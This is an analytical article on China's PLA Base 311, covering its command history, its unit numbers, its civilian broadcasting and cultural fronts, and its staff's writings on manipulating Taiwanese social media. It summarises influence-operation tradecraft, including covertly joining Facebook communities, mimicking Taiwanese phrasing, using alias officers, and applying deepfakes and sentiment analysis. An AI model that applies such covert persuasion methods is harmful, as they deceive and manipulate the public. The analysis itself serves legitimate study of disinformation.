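# PLA Base 311: China's Psychological Warfare Unit Facing Taiwan

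## What Base 311 is and how it fitted into the Chinese military

Base 311 is a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. It is headquartered in Fuzhou, in Fujian province, across the strait from Taiwan. It conducts propaganda and psychological warfare aimed mainly at a Taiwanese audience. In public, the PLA calls it Unit 61716. Elsa Kania's *The Role of PLA Base 311 in Political Warfare against Taiwan* (Global Taiwan Institute, 2017) gives its full name as the "Public Opinion Warfare, Psychological Warfare, and Legal Warfare Base".

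Analysts outside China study the base largely because they know of nothing else like it. *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds, 2018), a monograph from the US National Defense University, calls it the PLA's only publicly known organisation focused on psychological warfare. *The People's Liberation Army General Political Department* (Stokes and Hsiao, 2013) earlier described it as a working command for political warfare, a term the Global Taiwan Institute (2024) uses for propaganda, subversion, the courting of elites and shows of force that together wear down a target's resistance. According to Stokes and Hsiao, as reported in *Taiwan target of Chinese political warfare* (Lowther, 2013), Taiwan comes first because its democracy offers an alternative to the mainland's system, so its existence challenges the party's authority.

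Kania remarks that little information exists on the base itself. Outsiders have pieced together most of what they know from street addresses, the bylines of Chinese journal articles, public tenders and officers' career moves. These sources provide good evidence that two organisations are connected, but much weaker evidence of what either does day to day.

### The Three Warfares

The PLA calls the three items in the base's full name the Three Warfares. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, added them to PLA regulations in December 2003 when it revised its rules on political work. *中共「認知戰」操作淺析* (紀 and 林, 2025), an article by two former Taiwanese officers in a Taiwanese naval journal, gives this date and defines all three.

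Public opinion warfare means using traditional media and online platforms to influence what an audience reads and hears, so that public opinion favors China. One example is the China Huayi Broadcasting Corporation, a Fuzhou broadcaster that analysts regard as the base's commercial front. Kania found that its coverage of Taiwan was routinely negative, with much attention to political quarrels and social problems.

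Psychological warfare spreads fear and doubt so that the other side loses the will to resist. In a lecture published in Université Laval's *Au cœur des opérations d'influence chinoises* (2021), the French researcher Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer said that Chinese military flights near Taiwan serve this purpose. He read the flights as a message that defence is useless, and pointed out that Chinese media had presented one such incident as the rehearsal of an invasion and not as an exercise. The Heritage Foundation's *Winning Without Fighting* notes that Chinese psychological warfare addresses friends and people at home as well as the enemy.

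Legal warfare uses domestic and international law to justify China's actions and limit its opponent's options. The obvious example is the Anti-Secession Law of March 2005, which gives Beijing a basis in Chinese law for using "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes.

紀 and 林 treat psychological warfare as the core of the three types of warfare, with public opinion and law as two ways of producing a psychological effect, and they class all three as psychological warfare in a broad sense. This helps explain why analysts so often call Base 311 a psychological warfare unit even though its name covers all three. Costello and McReynolds describe the common aim as "discursive power", the ability to control perceptions and shape narratives to China's advantage. The work goes on in peacetime as well as in war.

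### From the General Political Department to the Strategic Support Force

Some parts of Base 311 are older than the base itself. *D. Other subordinate units affiliated with the Base 311* (2022) dates the base's founding to 2005, but only in passing, in a sentence about a company that started the same year. The text is a blog repost of one of several sections on the base in Charon and Jeangène Vilmer's (2021) study of Chinese influence operations for IRSEM, the research institute of the French armed forces ministry. If the 2005 date is right, the PLA set up the base within about two years of writing the Three Warfares into its regulations.

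In August 2011 the Taipei Times described a reorganisation of the base, drawing on reports that had appeared on Chinese military websites since March 2010. According to these reports, the PLA had turned the base into a centre for political warfare against Taiwan and merged into it Voice of the Strait, a radio station that had broadcast propaganda at the island since the 1950s. The base was to expand beyond radio into publishing and other areas of contact with Taiwan, including tourism. The Chinese reports called it "the cornerstone of the PLA's psychological warfare against Taiwan", a description that has some value as evidence because it comes from the Chinese side rather than a foreign analyst.

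The newspaper assigned the base to the "Nanjing Military Region's General Political Department", which conflates two levels of command. The General Political Department (GPD) was the political headquarters of the whole PLA, while the Nanjing Military Region was the regional command opposite Taiwan. Later work places the base under the GPD. Costello and McReynolds write that the GPD's Liaison Department ran political warfare in the broad sense, while Base 311 handled the more operational side, including psychological operations against Taiwan. Kania saw signs that the base also worked with, or for, the Liaison Department and the party's leading groups on Taiwan policy and Taiwan propaganda.

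Base 311 was a deputy corps leader grade organisation, one step above a division, with six regiments under it. A unit's grade matters more in the PLA than its commander's personal rank, because grade determines which organisations the unit may command and which it must obey. Costello and McReynolds believe that the base and its regiments would form the core of the PLA's psychological warfare forces in a war.

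The reforms that began in late 2015 abolished the GPD. Its administrative functions went to a new Political Work Department under the Central Military Commission, but Base 311 moved to the Strategic Support Force (SSF). The PLA established the SSF on 31 December 2015 for space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, and it lasted until April 2024. The literature contains no official announcement of the transfer, and analysts only gradually accepted that it had happened.

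A year after the SSF's creation, Costello (2016) wrote in an endnote to *The Strategic Support Force* that the new force did "appear" to have absorbed Base 311, though the base's status was not entirely clear. He cited two entries in a Chinese journal database that linked the two through their personnel. Two months later, Kania relied on similar evidence, a number of personnel transfers, and wrote that there was "not yet a definitive indication" of the move. She considered it plausible because most operational units of the former general departments seemed to be moving to the SSF.

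By October 2018 the doubt had gone, and Costello and McReynolds state as fact that the SSF inherited the base. Their confidence owes much to their method. They argue that the PLA reorganised with "bricks, not clay", moving whole organisations to new parents without changing their addresses, key staff or telephone numbers. They compared hundreds of tenders, contracts, articles and research papers to find where the same address or telephone number appeared under a new parent. *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun, 2021) mentions the transfer in one sentence and does not argue for it.

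Costello and McReynolds could not place the base within the SSF's known structure. They suggested that it belonged to either the SSF's own Political Work Department or, "perhaps more likely", the Network Systems Department, which ran cyber operations. Their organisation chart shows psychological operations with a question mark. Later accounts, including The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, which reports a RAND Corporation study, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, name only the Network Systems Department. They may well be right, but the evidence that the base moved to the SSF is stronger than the evidence for which department it reported to.

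### Unit numbers and subordinate units

PLA units use five-digit cover numbers to sign contracts and publish journal articles without revealing what they are. Blocks of these numbers belong to particular parent organizations, so outsiders can sometimes detect a change of command from a unit's new number. Costello and McReynolds found that the SSF had received the block from 32001 to 32099 and that its units were gradually moving over to it. They took a new number as a fairly good sign that the PLA had settled a unit's structure, grade and chain of command, and an old one as a hint that more changes were coming. In 2021 analysts still knew Base 311 as Unit 61716, so either its place in the SSF was still provisional or nobody outside had spotted a new number.

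The list of six regiments under the base comes from Stokes and Hsiao. IRSEM repeated their list, added addresses, and searched Chinese journals for authors who gave one of the regiments' numbers as their affiliation.

| Unit number | Address in Fuzhou | Supposed role | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61716 | 77 Meizhu Street | Base 311 itself | Sources agree |
| 61070 | 3 Meifeng Street | Network propaganda centre; perhaps also cyber operations | Chinese news item of 2009 for the centre; cyber role inferred by Stokes and Hsiao |
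| 61198 | 77 Meizhu Street | Translation bureau | Address on record; role inferred by Stokes and Hsiao |
| 61023, 61275, 61590, 61985 | – | Regiments of the base | Stokes and Hsiao's list, as IRSEM's section reports it |

At least one of the regiments probably has a public identity. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun report that Stokes thinks the broadcaster Huayi is the commercial persona of one of them. Unit 61070 is fairly firmly linked to the base, because several papers by the unit's members list the base's address, 77 Meizhu Street, as their own. A building at 3 Meifeng Street also houses the Huaxin Training Center, supposedly a hotel.

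Unit 61198 shares the base's address, and Stokes and Hsiao supposed that it was the translation bureau. IRSEM looked at what the unit's members had published. Wang Wei, a lead engineer there from at least 2011 to 2017, wrote about anonymous communication, trust in cloud services and detecting computer worms, often with colleagues from the National University of Defense Technology, one of the PLA's main research institutes. Other members wrote about satellite positioning, the computerisation of military finance, Japan's assimilation policy in colonial Taiwan and the American use of psychological warfare outside armed conflict. A 2010 article discussed how the two sides of the strait might build military trust.

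The French authors conclude that these interests match those of the base, and some do. Staff at the base could be expected to write papers on Taiwan and American psychological warfare, and these may have required reading in foreign languages. But none of the papers is about translation, and satellite positioning and army accounts have no obvious connection to propaganda. The publications strengthen the case that the unit belongs to Base 311, which the address had already suggested, but they add little support to the idea that it translates.

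The units' numbers all begin with 61, which IRSEM's section attributes to their affiliation, before the reforms, with the General Staff Department, the PLA's operational headquarters. Every other account puts the base under the GPD. The tables in Costello's article show that IRSEM was right about the pattern. Units of the General Staff Department did carry 61 numbers, among them a satellite reconnaissance bureau (61646) and a satellite communications station (61096), while units of the department in charge of armaments had numbers beginning with 63. Yet the same article lists Unit 61716 as a former GPD unit. The simplest explanation is that the General Staff Department and the GPD shared one block of numbers, in which case the prefix does not show which of the two a unit belonged to. None of these sources confirms this, but the evidence that the base belonged to the GPD is more direct than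 a prefix, and it includes the Chinese reports of 2010.

### Why the SSF took in psychological warfare

To explain why the SSF, a force built around satellites and hackers, included a propaganda unit, Costello and McReynolds start with theory. PLA writers treat cyber warfare (spying on and attacking computer networks), electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving radars and radios) and psychological warfare as parts of a single activity, information warfare. In 2012 Ye Zheng, an influential PLA theorist of the subject, proposed one integrated force for all three, and the SSF's cyber branch partly resembles his proposal.

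There was also a practical reason for bringing the units together. Under the old system, the cyber units answered to the General Staff and the psychological warfare units to the GPD. In a war, the PLA planned to combine them in a temporary "information operations group", with separate sub-groups for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. This plan relied on rival headquarters starting to cooperate at the outbreak of war or just before it, and on China not being taken by surprise. The SSF put the units in one organisation permanently, so that the peacetime structure would already be close to the wartime one.

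Psychological operators need to know whom they are addressing and what those people fear, and cyber units steal that kind of information. The RAND study reported by The Cipher Brief gives the example of the personal records that hackers took from the American credit agency Equifax in 2017, which could be used in future psychological warfare. Psychological operators can in turn make a network attack more damaging by exploiting the alarm it causes. Kania expected combining the two to make "cyber psychological warfare" more effective.

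Base 311 still fitted imperfectly into the SSF. The SSF grouped its forces by domain, meaning the space, network or electromagnetic environment in which they fight, and Costello pointed out that Chinese doctrine had not traditionally counted psychology as a domain. He could not tell whether the PLA meant to build a psychological force on a par with the others. Putting units under one headquarters also does not make them work together. Costello and McReynolds judged in 2018 that even the merger of cyber and electronic warfare, the best developed of these combinations, had so far consisted mostly of renaming and realignment.

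The move also split up the Three Warfares, which the GPD had kept together. According to 紀 and 林, the PLA reassigned them in January 2016. Psychological warfare went to the SSF, with Base 311 as the responsible unit, and public opinion warfare went to two bureaus of the new Political Work Department, one for online opinion and one for propaganda. They do not say who took over legal warfare. Costello and McReynolds, writing closer to the events, could not say what responsibility for psychological operations the Political Work Department retained, but supposed that the old Liaison Department had survived inside it in some form. They wondered whether the PLA was starting to separate psychological from political warfare, which would be awkward for a party's army because its propaganda has to carry the party's ideology as well as serve a military plan.

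The division was probably never as clean in practice as in the Taiwanese account. Five years after the supposed split, Charon and Jeangène Vilmer still described Base 311 as dedicated to all three warfares and said it ran several media companies, which is a form of public opinion work.

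## The case that Base 311 is a propaganda command working through broadcasters and civilian fronts

Base 311 seldom appears in public under its own name. Stokes and Hsiao argued in 2013 that it doesn't need to, because it reaches Taiwanese people through bodies that look civilian: a broadcaster, a publishing house, cultural forums and student exchanges. A culture company can talk to Taiwanese people about kinship more convincingly than an army that threatens their island. Stokes later recalled that he and Hsiao spent about a year on the research, without funding. Much of the later work starts from the sources they cited. Kania followed the base's officers and their public events in 2017, and Charon and Jeangène Vilmer added company registers, court papers and photographs in 2021.

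The French study sorts the base's instruments into media companies it controls, PLA units that answer to it, and "relaying platforms", which are mostly friendship and culture associations with former officers on their boards. The evidence is good for the media companies but much weaker for the associations.

### How analysts link a civilian body to a military unit

Public tenders from 2019 give the base's address as 77 Meizhu Street, which several of its sub-units and a public swimming pool also use. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer wondered whether the army used the address only for mail, but then found on satellite images what looks like a military compound a few dozen metres to the north. The street view on Baidu Maps, a Chinese map service, stops at the compound's presumed entrance. A shared address is only a reason to look further, since nobody supposes that the pool is a front for psychological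 warfare.

Officers who also hold civilian posts are better evidence, since a general who chairs a company is in a position to run it. Some officers use a second name in the civilian post so that they can appear in photographs at company events without a search for the chairman's name leading to the general. The second name tends to resemble the first, so analysts compare the written characters and then the faces.

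Chinese journals also print each author's employer. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer learned of a policy research centre inside the China Huayi Broadcasting Corporation (CHBC) from a 2014 article on the Taiwanese army's recruitment advertising. Mou Shan, who co-wrote it, signed another article in 2016 as a member of Unit 61716. Ai Ran, who wrote from CHBC's network centre in 2011, is listed elsewhere as a member of Unit 61070, the base's supposed network propaganda centre. These affiliations are hard to dismiss because authors normally supply them themselves. But two people can share a name, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun suspect that "Ai Ran" is a pseudonym.

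Company registers show that Unit 61716 was the sole shareholder of Haifeng, a publishing house founded in Fuzhou in 1993, until 2019. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer, who believe they were the first to describe this link, report that the unit invested 480 million yuan (about €61 million). That seems high for a provincial publisher, and the figure needs checking. In 2019 an office of the Fujian provincial government became the sole shareholder. They regard the change as cosmetic because they believe the same office oversees the base, so the army's control since 2019 is inferred rather than documented.

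### CHBC and its officers

Before CHBC took its present name on 1 November 1991, it was an FM station of Voice of the Strait. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer found the evidence in the judgment from a labour case that Dong Weiqiang brought against both broadcasters in 2013. The judgment mentions CHBC's origin and describes it as subordinate to Voice of the Strait. The passage they quote begins in a list of exhibits, so it may record what one side wanted an employment contract to prove rather than what the court decided. Still, the dispute was about a job, and neither side had an obvious reason to invent a military parent organisation.

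The rest of the case depends on individuals' posts and links. In the table, a documented post is one that a Chinese source states outright, while an inferred link relies partly on an analyst's reasoning.

| Person | Post at Base 311 | Post at CHBC | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng Changyu | Commander from 2005 | Chairman, according to Stokes and Hsiao | Inferred; Charon and Jeangène Vilmer could not confirm the CHBC post |
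| Song Haihang | Political commissar, 2005–2011 | President in 2006 | Both posts documented |
| Wang Shu | Commander from 2010 | Chairman, with his name in different characters | Both posts documented; the names sound almost the same |
| Yue Lei | Commander from about 2015 | Chairman, as "Qiu Yu" | Inferred, with several kinds of evidence |
| Chen Guojun | Deputy chief of staff in 2015 | Executive director in 2018 | Both posts documented; only the name connects them |
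| Ai Songru | None established | Managing director, also as "Ai Ke" | CHBC post documented; tie to the base inferred |

The clearest example is Major General Wang Shu, who wrote his name 王树 as an officer and 汪澍 as chairman of CHBC. The two names differ in sound only in the tone of the surname, but the different characters make them harder to connect through an online search. In 2015 he left to head the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute.

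Nobody announced a new commander. Kania noticed that from about the middle of that year Qiu Yu was chairing CHBC, and that she could find almost nothing else about him. She suggested that he might be the new commander under another name. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer found a candidate on a Chinese military forum, where a user had answered "Yue Lei" when another asked who succeeded Wang Shu. Yue (岳) and Qiu (邱) share the element 丘, and Lei (雷, thunder) contains Yu (雨, rain). Charon and Jeangène Vilmer then compared photographs of the general and the chairman and concluded that they showed the same man.

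The dates also fit. Yue became political commissar of a nuclear test base in Xinjiang in August 2018, and the last article they found naming Qiu as head of CHBC is from early September. They call the identification a very likely hypothesis, which seems fair. But the claim that Yue commanded Base 311 still depends on an anonymous forum user.

The evidence suggests that CHBC's chairman has been one of the base's two most senior officers, the commander or the political commissar. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer overstate the link when they write that every commander was also president of CHBC. They could not confirm this for Deng, and their own research shows that Song, the political commissar, held the title in 2006.

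Ai Songru and Chen Guojun both ran CHBC, a culture company, and both have written about psychological warfare. Kania describes Ai as a PLA specialist in psychological warfare who ran CHBC's daily business from at least 2011 under the name "Ai Ke". A published speech from 2012 gives his real name alongside his CHBC title. Before he joined the company, he had co-written a book on psychological warfare in Iraq and an article on the morale of Taiwanese soldiers. In the article he argued that the soldiers no longer knew whom or what they were fighting for after the independence-leaning Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency in 2000. In 2015 Chen published a study of American psychological operations that the General Political Department's Liaison Department had commissioned.

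### Voice of the Strait and the decline of radio

Voice of the Strait's ties to the military were never well hidden. The Fujian party committee and the Fuzhou military region set it up in 1958 to support China's ongoing attack on the Taiwanese-held Kinmen islands. It was first called the PLA's Fujian Front Broadcasting Station. It received a formal military designation in 1964 and its present name in 1984, and according to the Taipei Times it began broadcasting online in April 2000.

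The evidence that the station belongs to the base is fairly strong. The Chinese reports of 2010 described the merger, and Charon and Jeangène Vilmer add that Wang Shuangyang, the station's political commissar since 2016, had belonged to Unit 61716 since at least 2013. The station's own unit number is still unsettled. Stokes and Hsiao thought it was Unit 61985, because a former manager of the station had commanded that unit. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer lean towards Unit 61023, which has the same address as the station and has had the same leaders since 2016, but they suggest that both numbers may apply.

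Voice of the Strait and CHBC share a building in Fuzhou. Both broadcast radio and now also publish text, video and social media posts. They offer programmes in Mandarin, Hakka and Minnan, the language from which Taiwanese derives. CHBC's website listed reception in Taipei, Kaohsiung and Alishan, as well as in Beijing, Shanghai, Bangkok and Toronto, so Taiwan is not its only audience.

Radio aimed at Taiwan has been shrinking. *Targeting Taiwan* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, counted eight Chinese media organisations that had traditionally broadcast propaganda to the island, listing the PLA and the "PLA-managed" CHBC separately. Three civilian broadcasters had dropped political programmes for Taiwan and turned to lifestyle content for domestic listeners. Advertising rates suggest why, since a station that had made this change charged up to 6,006 yuan for a 30-second spot,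 while one still aimed at Taiwan charged at most 540. The researchers heard no commercial advertising on the PLA's programmes and supposed that the state paid for them.

The PLA cut its own radio output sharply for most of 2023 and then revived it a month before Taiwan's January 2024 election. DFRLab does not explain the cut, but the timing of the revival looks political. The station's website was active in the meantime, and in July 2023 it carried a false story that Taiwan was building a laboratory to make biological weapons on American orders. The story had begun in a Taiwanese newspaper, and civilian Chinese outlets picked it up at the same time.

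More recent reports describe activity that does not fit the picture of decline, but they do not link it to Base 311. Lingua Sinica's *Airwave Infiltration*, an undated article drawing on Taiwan's Liberty Times, reports on a Fujian station that comes through clearly on FM in eastern Taichung and at a mountain resort 2,000 metres up. The station belongs to the provincial government's media group, not the army. The volume of material has grown most visibly in short video. *Chinese state media amplify Taiwan opposition voices to undermine DPP government* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail, cites a count by the Taiwanese research group IORG of 1,076 official party media accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Those accounts posted some 560,000 videos in the last three months of 2025, about 18,000 of which discussed Taiwan. How much of this Base 311 produces, if any, is unknown.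 Douyin also reaches few people in Taiwan directly. DFRLab found that nearly all the commenters on such videos were in mainland China.

### Exchanges, a research centre and a hotel

CHBC also brings people together in person, and Kania lists three events from the second half of 2016. In August it helped organise an exchange in Fuzhou where college students from both sides of the strait competed in planning community activities. In September it invited students from leading Taiwanese universities to study the thought of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China. Both sides honour Sun, and the programme stressed his commitment to national unification. In November it marked the 150th anniversary of his birth with young delegates from Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao and the mainland. Its partners included the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government department for Taiwan policy. Qiu Yu spoke there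 in favour of the peaceful development of cross-strait relations and the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation.

CHBC's role in these events is documented, but the evidence linking the base to a research centre at Xiamen University is weaker. The Collaborative Innovation Center for the Peaceful Development of Cross-Strait Relations, founded in 2012, aims to become the world's most authoritative source of scholarship on Taiwan. It holds conferences and publishes in Chinese and English. Kania connects it to the base through Ai Songru, whom some sources describe as its executive director, and she takes the connection as a sign that the centre means to influence its foreign audiences. But the centre states openly that it works towards eventual reunification. Having one officer in a senior post is a good reason to read the centre's publications with care, but it does not show that the base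 chooses what the scholars write.

The Huaxin Training Center shares an address with Unit 61070, and Stokes and Hsiao listed it as a support facility for the base. It advertised itself as a hotel with 74 rooms on 13 floors, open since 2011. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer tried to reserve a room but could not do so on any booking site. Covid did not seem to be the reason, since other hotels nearby were at least partly open. They also found no guest reviews, and the map on the hotel's website placed it in the wrong part of Fuzhou. They concluded that the base runs "a fake hotel to hide a training center".

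They may be right that the hotel serves the army, and a local restaurant's company profile also ties it to Unit 61716. It is harder to establish that the hotel is "fake", because a guesthouse kept for an institution's own visitors would also have no public bookings or reviews, and the word "training" is on the sign.

Huaxin is also the Chinese name of CEFC China Energy, a private conglomerate that quickly grew very large, and CEFC's company magazine mentioned the training centre in 2011. The connections to CHBC are better documented. In 2012 Ai Songru publicly thanked Huaxin for its support, and in 2014 the two organisations ran a forum on Chinese culture together. An executive of a group that had taken over CEFC's Fujian company held a post at CHBC between 2012 and 2014. J. Michael Cole, a Taiwan-based analyst whom the French authors cite, said CEFC's think tank rented space in the base's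 offices.

All this amounts to a close partnership, but it does not show that the army controlled CEFC. CEFC's Fujian company and the base both date from 2005, which could easily be a coincidence. CEFC's later scandal adds little to the evidence. An American court convicted Patrick Ho, who had run the think tank, in a bribery case over business in Africa. The Chinese authorities detained the founder, Ye Jianming, in 2018, and the company went bankrupt in 2020. If the base had relied on CEFC for money or cover, it would have had to find another partner.

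### How the fronts differ from ordinary state media

CHBC says that it promotes Chinese culture and brings compatriots closer emotionally, and nothing in its public programme contradicts this. Chinese state broadcasters cover Taiwan's quarrels just as eagerly, and civilian offices run student exchanges with the same message. The Taiwan Affairs Office put its own name to the Sun Yat-sen anniversary.

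State broadcasters outside the army also conceal their role. According to DFRLab, a director at Fujian Media Group, a provincial state broadcaster, wrote that the group had deliberately registered a Facebook page on Minnan culture as an independent outlet because a state media label would arouse suspicion in Taiwan. Radio Free Asia's *Cross-strait shadows* (2025) traced a talk show called "Taiwan's Voice" to a Fujian state channel. The channel billed it as a joint production by news teams from both sides of the strait but did not name the Taiwanese partner. The reporters found that the show was recorded in a Taipei studio belonging to the broadcaster CTiTV.

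CHBC differs from these outlets because the people who run it have held a general's rank and written studies of enemy morale, which is unusual for provincial television executives. Kania expects the base behind CHBC to take on a combat role as well in a war. A sceptic could argue that CHBC is simply an offshoot of the radio station the PLA has run in Fujian since 1958. That would explain why officers manage it, but not why false names are used.

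The weakest part of this case is inferring what CHBC broadcasts from who runs it. No analyst has produced an order from the base to either broadcaster about a particular story, and the claim that the base helps develop Voice of the Strait's programmes goes back to a 2013 Chinese newspaper item relaying a Japanese report. But a commander who chairs the company has little need to send it written orders. The Taiwanese students of 2016 may have heard nothing at CHBC's events that a civilian official would not have told them. However, if Qiu Yu was Yue Lei, the company that invited them was headed, under a false name, by the serving commander of a psychological warfare base.

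## The case that Base 311 prepared covert manipulation of Taiwanese social media

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun argued in 2021 that Base 311 had spent years preparing to exploit the anonymity of social media in Taiwan. Facebook users there may have no idea who wrote a post, whereas CHBC listeners can find out that the station is Chinese. They based their study on articles that the base's staff had published in Chinese journals. Most studies of Chinese disinformation start with suspicious posts and try to trace their source, which is seldom possible.

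### Cognitive domain operations

The later articles draw on cognitive domain operations (CDO), a concept that has spread through the PLA since the late 2010s. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) described it as a new generation of psychological warfare meant to influence how an adversary thinks, both in peacetime and when leaders make decisions in war. Its theorists divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains, the last meaning the mind. They consider the cognitive domain decisive because, short of total destruction, a war ends when one side decides to stop.

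CDO mostly adds technology to psychological warfare, which has always targeted the mind. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) describes CDO as an attempt to update the Three Warfares for an age of AI. Much of the field has nothing to do with social media. PLA writers speak of "reading the brain" (working out what others think), "controlling the brain" (influencing them), "strengthening the brain" (improving their own side's performance) and "resembling the brain" (building better computers by imitating it).

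PLA researchers break a psychological operation into five steps, according to *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023). The attacker collects information on the target, creates content and transmits it. The target then takes it in, and the attacker gathers feedback on the effect. Big data is most useful for collecting information and gathering feedback, while techniques such as deepfakes help create the content.

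CDO is not yet official doctrine. A 2020 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University lists space, computer networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of war, but not cognition. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell whether the enthusiasts represented mainstream PLA opinion or were outliers competing for resources.

The concept has caught on since then. In *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), from an air force academy in Wuhan, trace it from ancient stratagems through mass-media propaganda to a present stage built on algorithms. They expect it to erase the line between peace and war. In *The Reasons, Characteristics and Coping Strategies of the New Media Platform*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2024), from a coast guard academy, call new media the main battlefield. A Chinese paper on detecting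 fake news, *认知域作战下的社交媒体虚假新闻检测模型* (2025), presents its software as a defence against enemy deception. In *Cognitive domain combat strategies and prospects*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), who are military medical psychologists, approach the subject through cultural differences between China and the West. Some of these writers may be attaching a popular label to what they already study.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun criticize Taiwanese researchers for not using the PLA's term, 认知域作战. The scholar Puma Shen writes 认知领域作战, and the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese think tank, writes 认知作战, "cognitive warfare". The difference in meaning is slight, since 域 and 领域 both mean "domain", but Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun reason that anyone who had read the authoritative PLA texts would have adopted the PLA's term. They have better evidence in the institute's case, because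 its annual report cites no PLA sources on the subject.

The wording alone is weaker evidence. In January 2020 Taiwan's defence ministry published a translation of Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article that gives the PLA's term once and then adopts 認知領域作戰 as shorthand, so the translator clearly knew the right term. Taiwanese officers have kept their own vocabulary, and *中共對我國認知作戰* (劉嘉杰, 2025), an article in a Taiwanese army journal, still uses the think tank's version.

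### What the base's staff wrote

Most of the articles below come from Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues added the article on Facebook in their 2023 RAND paper, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*.

| Date | Authors | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Ai Ran | CHBC, online editor | Taiwan's microblogs |
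| November 2014 | Zhong Zhigang, Jiang Hongxing | CHBC and Voice of the Strait | New media in support of radio |
| August 2015 | He Zipeng, Yue Hong, Li Yunmeng | Base 311 | The 2014 Taipei mayoral election |
| September 2015 | Yi Shaojie, Yao Chunling | Not given | The Sunflower Movement |
| May or October 2016 | Wang Fangzhou | CHBC | Taiwanese media after the 2016 election |
| 2018 | Weng and Chen | Base 311 | Facebook |
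| October 2018 | Liu Huiyan and three others | Base 311 and the National University of Defense Technology | Equipment for CDO |
| June 2019 | Li Bicheng, Hu Huaping, Xiong Yao | One co-author from Base 311 | An "intelligent agent model" |

Ai Ran had already noticed in 2011 that Taiwanese people were using social media to organise politically. The article recommends that propagandists start and steer topics on microblogs, and also use blogs and forums. It suggests using "opinion leaders" to turn a debate when necessary, for example by inviting pro-China experts to open accounts. A press office could do nearly all of this openly. More notably, the article describes Twitter as the most open platform and mentions that it could be used through its API, which lets software post automatically.

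Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun think Ai Ran may be Ai Songru, CHBC's managing director. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer treat Ai Ran as a member of Unit 61070 who had written on newspaper commentary and on storytelling in military reporting. Both could be right, and in either case Ai Ran worked for the base or its front.

Three years later, Zhong and Jiang wrote that Facebook and Twitter had completely changed propaganda. They told colleagues to study young Taiwanese and write in a style and vocabulary familiar to them. Even so, Zhong and Jiang worked for broadcasters and, unsurprisingly, mainly wanted new media to help radio.

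Two events in Taiwan in 2014 made the subject more urgent. The Sunflower Movement, a protest against a trade agreement with China, spread through social media, and Ko Wen-je won the Taipei mayoralty with a campaign that relied on it. He, Yue and Li studied Ko's victory and noted that he was the first politician in Taiwan to adjust his messages using big data. They were also worried because they believed social media had helped turn opposition to one agreement into general hostility to China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun see a motive for manipulation in the base staff's conclusion that social media was damaging the prospects for unification. A month later Yi and Yao called the internet the "fuse" of the protests and recommended setting up pages on Taiwanese networks, personalising the content and building a following.

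After the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency in January 2016, Wang Fangzhou wrote that Taiwanese media were becoming more favourable to independence. He urged China to "strengthen awareness of online public opinion intervention" (强化网络舆论干预意识). Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun date the article to May 2016 in their text but to October in the note. October is more likely, because the note also gives the journal and page numbers.

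Wang's main proposal for "intervention" was for mainland scholars to join Taiwanese online media and argue with users there, which need not be covert because they could use their own names. He also advised using cartoons and video to make the material look less like propaganda. His praise for the Diba Expedition, in which mainland internet users flooded Taiwanese Facebook pages, suggests that he still had people in mind rather than automated accounts.

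In 2017, a graduate student outside the base gave explicit advice on blending in. Lai Dongwei, of the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute, warned that a single sentence in a northern mainland style would stand out in Taiwanese online communities, where people mix Mandarin with Southern Min. He recommended wording with a "Taiwanese flavor".

Weng and Chen's 2018 article is the clearest description of deception written by the base's own researchers. They recommended joining existing Facebook communities, taking part in harmless conversations without attracting attention, and introducing the desired political message when the time was right. Marcellino and colleagues think the article was probably meant as a how-to guide. It is hard to read as advice for an official broadcaster, since the method works only if the other members do not know who has joined them.

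In the October 2018 article on equipment, Liu and colleagues complained that there was "little research" on technology for cognitive operations on mainstream social networks, and said more work was needed on Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan. They called for faster research on real-time publishing to these platforms, speech synthesis using deep learning, and big-data analysis of trends in users' feelings. In terms of the PLA's five steps, the base's writers had moved on from transmission, their main concern since 2011, to creating content and measuring its effect.

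Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun read this as a proposal to produce disinformation, including deepfakes. That reading goes somewhat beyond the passages they quote, since a unit with two radio stations could use synthetic speech to read ordinary bulletins, and advertisers routinely analyse sentiment. The advice on obtaining the technology is more suspicious. Liu and colleagues wanted to lease existing platforms and buy or absorb "mature local" capabilities while "ensuring secrecy". "Local" may refer to propaganda organisations in Fujian, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun think it could also mean people in Taiwan, who might or might not know whom they were helping.

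### The engineers of Unit 61070

Unit 61070, the base's supposed network propaganda centre, combined an interest in Taiwanese politics with skill with networks. Hu Huaping was its chief engineer from 2007 to 2017 and a professor at the National University of Defense Technology. Most of his papers concern defensive subjects, such as detecting intrusions, computer worms and attacks that overload a server, but in 2009 he lectured at a university in Lanzhou on the psychological warfare that the American and Taiwanese militaries were waging online.

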